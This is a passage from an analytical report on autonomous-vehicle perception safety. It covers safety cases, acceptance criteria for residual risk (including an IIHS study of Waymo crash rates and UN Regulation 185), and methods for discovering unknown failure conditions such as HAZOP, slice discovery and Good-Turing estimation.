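- a lag in safety assurance, where the risk analysis still describes an earlier design.

Changes to sensors cause similar problems. When a new lidar has a different range or resolution, engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensor data, but they sometimes postpone this.

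One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement for an update is that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This trade-off may be sensible for overall performance, but it is risky as a safety rule. Under ISO 21448's separate test for specific road users, finding more adults does not make up for missing more children. Another participant's company calculates accuracy for every scenario and uses the worst result, which is much closer to what a safety case needs.

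The study can't show how common these problems are, because Saeeda and Abraham chose participants for their roles and did not inspect any company's requirements. The interview guide also asked about changing requirements and their consequences, which probably brought out more problems than a neutral question would have. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would affect any safety case that is updated less often than the network.

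### When one model does everything

A pure end-to-end model drives straight from sensor data without producing a list of objects that engineers can compare with the real scene. They therefore can't measure the frame-level miss rates on which *The missing link* bases its argument. They can still count collisions or late braking in a given scenario, but these are much rarer than missed frames, so measuring their rates takes far more testing.

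The published safety evidence for end-to-end driving models is still limited. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most of it is benchmark results and that formal verification is far less developed. *Argus* (2025) notes that these models lack the explicit safety boundaries of modular systems and adds a monitor that can take over when it detects a hazard.

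*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at a safety case for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions and a written explanation. Because the model takes instructions, a passenger can introduce a new hazard, for instance by telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

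Yu and colleagues extended the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions as well as dangerous ones. They applied it to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator, across nine situations such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. From this they developed two reusable argument templates, one to support the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second claim is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

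The claims about instructions in this safety case depend on one of its other goals, that SimLingo processes information from its camera properly. Whether "overtake now" is dangerous depends on whether a car is coming the other way, so a model that misses the oncoming car will accept the instruction. The two templates do not break the camera goal down into cases of fog, glare or hidden pedestrians, and Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work. They also state in the safety case that SimLingo runs in a simulator with a single type of sensor, so the top claim does not extend to public roads.

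Large language models make the safety argument harder. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering, since a correct decision is useless if the model reaches it too late. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. The carmaker may also depend on an outside company for the model, and therefore for part of the evidence.

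For now, a developer who wants a strong safety case has good reason to keep an intermediate output that engineers can check, as Waymo does with its explicit list of objects. This helps only if the planner uses that output. A model could draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still compute its path from other internal signals that don't represent the person.

### The risk of arguing only one side

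People who write a safety case usually want the product to be released, and the format involves collecting support for a conclusion they already hold. Safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that this invites confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

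The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review, which found the safety case full of errors and said that it "missed the key dangers". This is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but it does not show that the engineers would have found the dangers without one.

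Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the most developed reply. It has engineers document their search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. It also describes a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. Outside reviewers help too, but they usually get involved late and only occasionally.

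A countercase for the stop-sign network could start with the 95% requirement. Its author would regroup the existing test frames by individual sign and check whether the network missed any sign in every frame. This would take little extra work and could overturn the claim.

The reply is less convincing where no such test exists. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that finding defeaters is laborious and relies on analysts' judgement, which can be biased here too. Assigning the countercase to people who gain nothing from the release would reduce this bias, but they can still raise only the doubts that occur to them.

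## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides?

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of acceptance criterion to the developer. There are four main principles for making that choice, and the same car can pass under one and fail under another.

### Four ways to set the limit

One principle is that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use. The public already lives with the risk of the old system, and the developer has data on it. But a new system can pass with the same weaknesses as the old one. For example, a successor to the Honda from the night tests would pass even if it hit the mannequin just as often. The first driverless cars also had no predecessor, so they had to be compared with human drivers.

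British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A developer has to make every improvement unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis has 45 crashes a year in low sun, and a better camera costing $2,000 per car would halve that number. Over five years, the cameras would prevent about 112 crashes at roughly $18,000 each. The developer would probably have to fit them, even if the fleet were already safer than human drivers. A drawback of this test is that it relies on estimates of cost and benefit that usually come from the developer. It could also allow a severe weakness to remain because fixing it is too expensive, so British regulators combine the test with an upper limit on tolerable risk.

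A positive risk balance means that automated cars cause less harm in total than human drivers would on the same roads. Whether they do can be tested directly against crash records. However, the total does not show who gets hurt, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat.

New UN rules instead compare the car with a "competent and careful human driver". This benchmark excludes drunk drivers, and engineers can apply it to one situation at a time. A careful driver would brake for a pedestrian in reflective strips, so a car that doesn't brake fails the comparison, however well it performs on average.

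But this comparator can also be too lenient. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. With the same braking, an automated car that reacts in half a second stops a metre short. If its developer lengthened the reaction time to one second to reduce unnecessary braking, the car would still match the human driver but would hit a pedestrian it could have avoided.

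### Where the figure of 68% comes from

The best independent evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

Three researchers started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA about vehicles able to drive without a human under set conditions. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property or during manual driving, events that were not really crashes, and two unusable reports, which left 736. Many of these were trivial, so they read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes,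 64 of which involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles, without motorways | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate compared with humans' (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| With non-fatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| With a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
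| With a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where the difference was largest, but this hardly affects the overall difference. At each city's human rate, there would have been about 192 crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

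The data have several problems. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions, and deciding which crashes a person would report is subjective. Only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage, so the result doesn't apply to other companies. The human benchmark for San Francisco includes Oakland and other areas outside Waymo's service area at the time. Official mileage for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, though Teoh and colleagues found this did not substantially affect their conclusions.

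The injury figure needs more caution, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody on board. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so part of the 81% reduction is not due to better driving.

These problems are unlikely to account for the whole two-thirds difference in the overall crash rate. Counting every "maybe" as a crash biased the comparison against Waymo, and earlier studies using other methods found reductions of 55% and 64%. But the size of the advantage depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers cause half of human crashes in a tenth of the miles. The remaining drivers would have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 43% lower than theirs.

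The study's data end in December 2024, and the driverless Waymo cars in it did not use freeways, so it does not cover Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes in 2026. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the study.

### How a good average can hide a bad condition

The invented fleet below has the same average crash rate as Waymo, but it is three times as dangerous as human drivers in low sun.

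| | Low sun | Other times | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of miles | 5% | 95% | |
| Human crashes per million miles | 6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Fleet crashes per million miles | 18 | 0.4 | 1.28 |

There is a simple limit on how bad the hidden condition can be. If the fleet and human drivers cover the same mix of conditions, then

$$\frac{\text{fleet rate in the condition}}{\text{human rate in the condition}} \le \frac{r}{s}$$

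where $r$ is the fleet's overall crash rate divided by the human one, and $s$ is the share of human crashes that happen in that condition. The two sides are equal when all of the fleet's crashes happen there. In the example, $r$ is 0.32 and $s$ is 7.5%, so the fleet could be up to 4.3 times as dangerous as human drivers in low sun. The average therefore rules out disaster in common conditions but says very little about rare ones.

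Darkness is common enough for a rough check of whether Waymo's advantage holds there. In the study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares are not crash rates, because nobody has published the mileage by lighting. If Waymo and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about 52% lower than human drivers' in the dark and 74% lower in the light. Waymo's advantage in the dark would disappear only if its share of miles in the dark were less than half that of human drivers, which seems unlikely for a taxi service. So Waymo is probably safer than the average driver at night as well, though by a smaller margin.

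The same reasoning does not work for pedestrians wearing reflective strips or people half hidden by parked cars. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have only about four reportable pedestrian crashes of any kind. Waymo had one, which is too few to sort by clothing or posture.

A crash rate also leaves out errors that happen not to end in a crash. Waymo's school-bus violations and its autumn entries into closed freeway lanes involved no reported collisions, so they would not have raised the crash rate, even though they showed that the software repeated the same mistake.

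### Is it acceptable if one group is worse off?

Operators can often avoid the trade-off in a condition such as low sun. If the invented fleet stopped driving in low sun and human drivers covered those miles, the combined rate would fall from 1.28 to 0.68 crashes per million miles. A good average is therefore a weak reason to keep the fleet driving in a condition where it is known to crash more often than human drivers.

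Failures that affect particular groups of people are harder to deal with, because an operator can't exclude those groups from the street. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, including 10 wheelchair users, and a fleet that replaced those drivers would injure 45, but 15 of them would be wheelchair users.

The case for allowing the fleet is that each year of delay means 55 more injuries. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices (GHSA), makes a related complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

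The case against deploying the fleet is that wheelchair users would face a higher risk, without being able to opt out, so that other people could be safer. The developer would also know about the weakness in advance. Usually, the developer could first retrain the network or lower the cars' speed on busy streets. The objection seems stronger than the harm from waiting if a fix takes two months, but insisting on a fix that would take ten years would leave hundreds of other people injured.

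One possible rule is that no group of road users may be at greater risk than it would be with human drivers. ISO 21448's separate test for specific road users is close to this, but it does not specify which risks are unreasonable. A network could meet such a rule without detecting all groups equally well. For example, it might miss children more often than adults and still hit fewer children than human drivers do. A rule requiring equal detection rates could be met by making the network worse at detecting adults, which would help no one.

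The groups also have to be fixed in advance. A developer who compares 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms even if the fleet performs equally well for all of them. For small groups, crash data will be too sparse, so the evidence has to come from controlled tests like those with the mannequins.

Many people want more than parity with human drivers. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) cites its own survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones and 3% wanted less strict ones. The survey also found that 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to show that the cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test could reveal clustered errors much earlier than crash records if it covered enough conditions.

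### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover vehicles that perform the whole driving task, from level 3 upwards (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

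The rules require a manufacturer to have:

- a safety management system, with audits, that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road;
- a safety case showing that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk;
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, including evidence that the test environments are credible;
- a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting safety problems to the authorities.

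Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The requirements for perception are equally general. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft that a UN working party approved that January, quotes a requirement to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task. The draft sets no maximum miss rate, overall or for any condition. It is more specific about the operational design domain, for which manufacturers must describe the area, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. If that description includes darkness, an assessor can ask for evidence from darkness, but the description probably would not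 include reflective clothing.

An amendment proposed in June would increase scrutiny of simulation by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Both industry and consumer advocates have criticized the comparator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected that nobody can currently quantify "competent and careful" and asked for measurable, scenario-based criteria. It also called the rule that a car's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, partly because sensors can be blocked. Consumer Reports likewise considers a hypothetical driver insufficient without objective criteria.

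Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment of the result so that a safety case does not become an unreviewed statement by the manufacturer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems across complex real-world scenarios. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a reason to train better assessors, because a manufacturer that chooses its own comparator and also judges the outcome has too much freedom.

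A guidance document that went to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026 is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The working group's proposed wording on the comparator, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they determine and apply it. They may start from a reference driver or from desired behaviour, or combine approaches, and no approach counts as better than another. If they use data on real drivers, they need to select and process it appropriately.

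This flexibility matters a great deal for clustered errors. Under the proposed wording, a manufacturer could compare its car with a careful driver in each situation, and would then have to explain a failure in low sun, or it could compare average crash rates with those of sober drivers and might never notice the failure. Much therefore depends on whether the approval authority asks for results by condition.

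Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027. GTR 26 has no equivalent date, because each party to the 1998 agreement follows its own national process. A party can adopt all or part of the text, or notify the forum that it cannot, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

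Work on revisions has already begun. In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies handle data, training and changes, so that they would not need a new approval for each model update. That would save a lot of work, but each company would then have to rely on its own process to find any new weakness that retraining creates.

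### Europe and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which later acts have amended, covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, as well as automated valet parking. It includes missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight under "operational safety", and its critical scenarios include low sun that dazzles cameras. The manufacturer must submit its acceptance criteria and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, and the approval authority or its technical service assesses the system.

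The original text defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. "Overall" suggests an average, and the invented fleet would pass that test. But "situations" could mean that the comparison must also hold in low sun, where the fleet would fail.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, which by law must be objective. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes, but not the miles driven, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate.

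For now, an American developer can largely choose its own limit on residual risk. Federal regulators usually step in only after a problem has appeared on the road, though states can impose their own limits, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and its proposed topics include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

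## How are unknown failure conditions found before release?

An authority that asks for results by condition will get them only for the conditions on the developer's list. ISO 21448 therefore also requires developers to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, though Wan found no mature method for doing so. Existing methods differ mainly in how much prior knowledge they assume. A checklist is limited to conditions that experts can imagine. Ordinary driving on public roads needs no list, but a test fleet may cover millions of kilometres before it meets a rare condition.

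### Expert analysis

Safety engineers first used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) in chemical plants. Analysts list the parameters of each part of a system, combine them with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and ask what could go wrong in each case. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues were the first to apply the technique extensively to computer vision, and they made the resulting checklist public. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* includes these entries for the number of light sources in a scene.

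| Guide word | Meaning | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | There is no light source | The sensor records only its own noise |
| More | There are more light sources than expected | The whole image is overexposed, or there are too few shadows for software that relies on them |
| Less | There are fewer light sources than expected | Parts of the scene are too faint |

The full list has over 1,000 entries. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes how to use it to find gaps in a test dataset. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) extended the study to lidar in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* and found that lidar shares many risk factors with cameras.

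Guide words prompt experts to consider cases they might otherwise skip. For example, applying "more" to the reflectance of clothing would lead to reflective strips. But because the strips help human drivers, an analyst could easily conclude that they also make a pedestrian easier for a car to detect. It took a track test to show that some cars do not brake for pedestrians wearing them. The checklist also covers computer vision in general, so analysts cannot use it to find what is missing from a particular network's training data.

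In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) starts from expert judgement and then checks it against recordings. The thesis uses a test car with four lidar sensors on its roof and a neural network that detects other cars. The data contain roughly 20,000 labelled instances, mostly from European motorways.

With help from lidar experts and safety researchers, Adee built a Bayesian network, a diagram of how conditions influence each other, with a table of probabilities for each. In the diagram, three conditions directly affect whether the system misses a car: occlusion (something hides the car), reflections from the road, and truncation (the car is partly outside the sensor's field of view). Adee calculated the probabilities from counts, so if the system missed 30 of 100 largely hidden cars in otherwise identical conditions,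 the table entry is 30%. Adee calculated separate tables for areas of 20 by 10 m around the test car, because a weakness may exist only at some distances or angles.

The next step is to look for conditions the experts left out. For each car in a second set of recordings, the method uses the tables to look up how probable the actual result was. A result counts as surprising if it ranks among the least probable few per cent, as missing a fully visible car would, for instance. The method flags a scene when its share of surprising results exceeds that percentage. Experts then examine the flagged scenes and decide whether each reflects a new triggering condition or chance.

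This threshold is low. At 5%, a scene with 20 cars should contain one surprising result on average, so two are enough to flag it. If the results were independent, about a quarter of ordinary scenes would be flagged by chance. The experts therefore have many false alarms to sort through, but they are less likely to overlook a real problem.

In Adee's case study, this process identified traffic density as a new triggering condition. A new condition passes the test if adding it to the diagram reduces the number of flagged scenes. Traffic density may partly stand in for occlusion, since cars in heavy traffic hide one another and the four occlusion categories describe this only roughly. The discovery is still useful because the experts had not included it at first. Rare conditions are much harder to find this way, since a condition that affects one car in 10,000 would appear about twice in a dataset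 of this size.

### Covering combinations

Situation coverage arranges known conditions in a grid, with one cell for each combination, so engineers can see which ones they have not tested. With five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, ten kinds of object and six road layouts, the grid has 1,200 cells. Engineers can reduce the work by testing every pair of values instead of every full combination, which takes as few as 60 tests here. But Waymo's utility pole collision required three features of the scene to coincide, and tests that cover every pair can still miss a combination of three.

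In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a grid for the condition of the camera itself. Its 22 factors, in five groups, include a misaligned lens, ageing electronics, scratches and electromagnetic interference. Each factor has two or three states, and experts rule out combinations that cannot occur. Each remaining combination becomes part of a requirement, for example that the network must detect pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away despite those camera problems.

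The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, a manageable total of 252, but each grid only combines factors within one group. A scratched lens is in the "usage" group, while sensor saturation, which low sun can cause, is in the "environment" group. No grid therefore includes low sun shining on a scratched lens, although the scratch may matter most then. Combining all five groups would produce about 80 million cells. Shahbeigi and colleagues present no experiment and leave the choice of which combinations to test first to future work. A separate standard, ISO 34505, offers some criteria for that choice, including a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity (ISO, 2025).

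### Searching a network's errors for weak groups

Coverage grids show what engineers have not tested, but not where a network is weak. Slice discovery uses the network's errors on a set of test images to look for groups of images, called slices, with an unusually high error rate. A developer needs to know what the images in a slice have in common, so putting all the errors into one group would not help.

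Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, developed an algorithm to find conditions in which a vision model fails systematically. Experts first choose the dimensions to examine, such as age, clothing colour and blur. The algorithm cuts each pedestrian out of the test images and passes the cut-outs to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each dimension, CLIP compares the cut-out with a description of each option, such as dark or bright clothing, and assigns the best match. This produces a table with one row per pedestrian, listing the labels and whether the network under test made an error.

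A search program called SliceLine then checks every label and every pair of labels. It ranks the groups by

$$\text{score} = 0.95\left(\frac{e_S}{e}-1\right) - 0.05\left(\frac{n}{n_S}-1\right)$$

where $e_S$ is the error rate in the group, $e$ the rate for all pedestrians, $n_S$ the size of the group and $n$ the total number of pedestrians. The first term favours groups with many errors, and the second counts against small groups. A group with 10% of the pedestrians and three times the average error rate scores 1.45. With the same error rate but only 1% of the pedestrians, a group scores −3.05, and it would need more than six times the average error rate to score above zero. SliceLine ignores groups smaller than that. These settings prevent it from reporting flukes, but they also make it poor at finding rare conditions.

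CLIP often assigns the wrong label, which makes a weak group look better than it is because the group includes people who do not belong there. The algorithm corrects for this with

$$e_S = \frac{q\,e_1-(1-p)\,e_0}{p+q-1}$$

The error rate is $e_1$ among people labelled "dark clothing" and $e_0$ among everyone else. The share of labels that are correct is $p$ for "dark clothing" and $q$ for the opposite label. Human reviewers estimate $p$ and $q$ by checking 60 samples of each label.

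Suppose that $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.9, and that the network misses 17% of people labelled as wearing dark clothing and 6.5% of the others. The corrected miss rate for people who really wear dark clothing is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.17 - 0.2 \times 0.065}{0.7} = 0.20$$

If $p$ and $q$ add up to about 1, the labels provide almost no information about the clothing, so the algorithm discards the group. The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they are sometimes related, which is unsurprising because a badly lit pedestrian is difficult for both models. They derived extra terms for this case but left them out of the algorithm because estimating them takes too much human work. The final ranking merges the groups found with and without the correction.

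They first tested the algorithm on artificial data with known weak groups. When the labels were good, it found essentially all of these groups even without the correction. When the labels were poor, the correction helped it find many more but also caused some false alarms.

Another test used 202,599 celebrity portraits whose attributes were already labelled. The network under test, a general image classifier, recognised that the picture showed a person 94.4% of the time, but it often failed when the person wore a hat. The seven worst groups the algorithm found all involved hats, and they included the six worst groups according to the true labels. For women with hats, the true error rate was 69%, while the estimate was 38% with CLIP's labels and 61% after correction. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%.

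The last analysis covered pedestrians in two sets of road images and one set of railway images. For each network, the table shows which of the five top-ranked groups had the highest corrected error rate.

| Network and images | Average error rate | Worst group | Corrected error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k (road) | 5.7% | Occluded people, image not blurry | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes (road) | 1.5% | Adults with dark skin | 10.5% |
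| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 (railway) | 64.4% | Young people with dark skin | 100% |

These figures are more useful for suggesting what to investigate than as measurements. All five top groups for BDD100k include the label "not blurry", which is odd because a sharp image should make detection easier. In the human check, only 48% of these labels were correct, compared with 71% of the "blurry" labels. The denominator in the correction is therefore 0.19, so a difference of one percentage point in the observed error rate changes the corrected rate by almost four points. The occlusion result is more credible because its label came from the dataset itself, and it also agrees with what Khoshkdahan and colleagues found about hidden legs.

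For Cityscapes, only 55% of the "dark skin" labels were correct, so that finding also needs checking with better labels. The test images included the Cityscapes training set, which probably made the network look better than it would on new streets. For the railway images, the reported difference from the average implies an error rate of 110% in the worst group, so the reported 100% is apparently a cap.

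The algorithm also leaves out the smallest pedestrians in the images, who are usually far away, because their labels are unreliable and size would otherwise dominate the results. As in other studies of recorded images, lighting or location may also explain the link with skin tone.

### Searching without fixed dimensions

Other methods do not need experts to choose dimensions first. They use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then look for clusters of similar images on which the tested model makes many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three of these methods on the celebrity portraits.

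| Method | Images in its top group | Error rate | Description of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | None provided |
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | Several, such as "a photo of the vocalist person" |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

DOMINO put 64% of the network's errors into one group, which is too broad to be much use. Only SVM-FD's description mentioned hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues found it hard to tell from sample images what distinguished any of the three groups, and concluded that their method gives developers more to act on.

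That conclusion is fair for a developer who already knows which dimensions matter, but Spotlight's result is more interesting for finding unknown conditions than the conclusion suggests. The group Spotlight found had a much higher error rate than the 69% for women with hats. This is partly because Spotlight uses the errors to form its groups, but the expert-chosen dimensions may also have missed something. A developer could run both kinds of search, ask people to study any group that the fixed dimensions don't explain, and test their explanation on new images.

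### Generating new scenarios

Searching recorded images cannot reveal a condition that nobody recorded, but engineers can create new conditions in simulation. The simplest way is to generate scenarios at random, but this spends most of the time on easy cases. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to look for difficult ones. One model writes a scenario, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. The scenario then runs in a simulator. If the robot being tested succeeds in at most 45 of 50 runs, has more than 24 collisions, or reaches fewer than three-quarters of its targets, the framework generates variations of that scenario. Otherwise, it tries a different one.

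Hodge and colleagues tested scenarios generated by language models on a simulated robot that uses lidar to avoid obstacles in a circular arena while visiting numbered tiles in order. They compared 512 generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each scenario 50 times. The generated scenarios led to fewer successful runs and more collisions than the random ones. In one generated scenario, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. Engineers can use the written descriptions of such scenarios to identify possible triggering conditions to investigate.

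The language models' scenarios may have been harder only because they were more crowded, so the comparison does not show that the models are better at finding subtle weaknesses. Their scenarios usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random scenarios used a range of numbers. Random scenarios that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the models' scenarios exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, and a failure in one of those would not count against a robot designed for at most 10. The random scenarios covered the arena more evenly, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

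The experiment tested navigation with a simple lidar sensor, not a neural network that interprets road scenes. The basic loop could work for such a network only if the simulator produces realistic sensor data.

### Does a simulated trigger work like the real one?

ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Qualification of virtual test environments*, published on 7 October 2026, addresses whether simulation results are trustworthy. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from 5 November, the standard is used to assess how well a simulation performs, how its developers built it and how people use it. Manufacturers can use such an assessment to support their evidence under UN Regulation 185.

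According to ISO (2026), the standard covers open-loop testing, in which the software processes a fixed sequence of inputs, and closed-loop testing, in which the software's decisions change what happens next. ISO intends the standard for developers, testing organisations and regulators. Its two project leaders had earlier worked on a related method, which they checked against physical track tests. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* by Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues describes that method.

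ISO/PAS 34506 does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, including sensor models. A sensor model determines how low sun or rain appears in the simulated camera's images, so a developer needs separate evidence that simulated glare affects the network as real glare does. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that images made by generative AI can differ from real ones in ways that bias the results.

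The most direct way to check a simulation is to recreate real scenes in it and compare the network's errors case by case. Suppose a network misses the pedestrian in 20 of 100 real approaches towards low sun and in 20 of the 100 simulated copies. If the real and simulated misses match in only four approaches, the number expected by chance, the simulation gives the right average miss rate but doesn't show which approaches are dangerous. If they match in 18, the simulation is a much better guide to where the network fails.

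Even an imperfect simulator can help find problems, because engineers can recreate a simulated failure on a test track to see if it is real. Simulated successes are harder to check because there are usually far too many to repeat on a track. Simulation is therefore better for finding triggering conditions than for showing that none remain.

### When to stop looking

However many conditions a developer finds, there could always be more. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much is still unseen while working on codebreaking during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. After $N$ observations, of which $n_1$ are of a kind seen only once, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately

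$$\Pr(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

The reason can be seen by removing one of the $N$ observations at random. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once, which has probability $n_1/N$. The next observation is in nearly the same position, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about $n_1/N$.

In the invented example below, a developer collects 200 missed pedestrians from ordinary driving and sorts them by triggering condition.

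| Triggering condition | Missed pedestrians |
| --- | --- |
| Low sun | 90 |
| Legs hidden by a parked car | 62 |
| Rain on the lens | 25 |
| Flickering shadows from trees | 11 |
| Two other conditions, seen twice each | 4 |
| Eight other conditions, seen once each | 8 |

The estimate is 8/200, so about 4% of future misses would come from conditions not yet on the list. If the fleet misses a pedestrian once every 10,000 km, a new condition would cause a miss about once every 250,000 km. The developer can compare this rate with the part of the acceptance criterion set aside for unknown conditions and keep searching until the rate is low enough. The estimate is rough because it depends on just eight observations, and the true value could plausibly be 2% or 7%.

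The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same kind of driving as future observations. Failures found by a targeted search, such as the one by Hodge and colleagues, don't meet this assumption because the search is designed to change how often each condition appears. Data from summer in Phoenix would also be a poor guide to winter in Hamburg.

The estimate will be too low if new conditions tend to arrive in bursts, because few of them will then appear exactly once. For example, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, producing seven records of what was arguably a single event. Counting each condition at most once per day and area would reduce this error.

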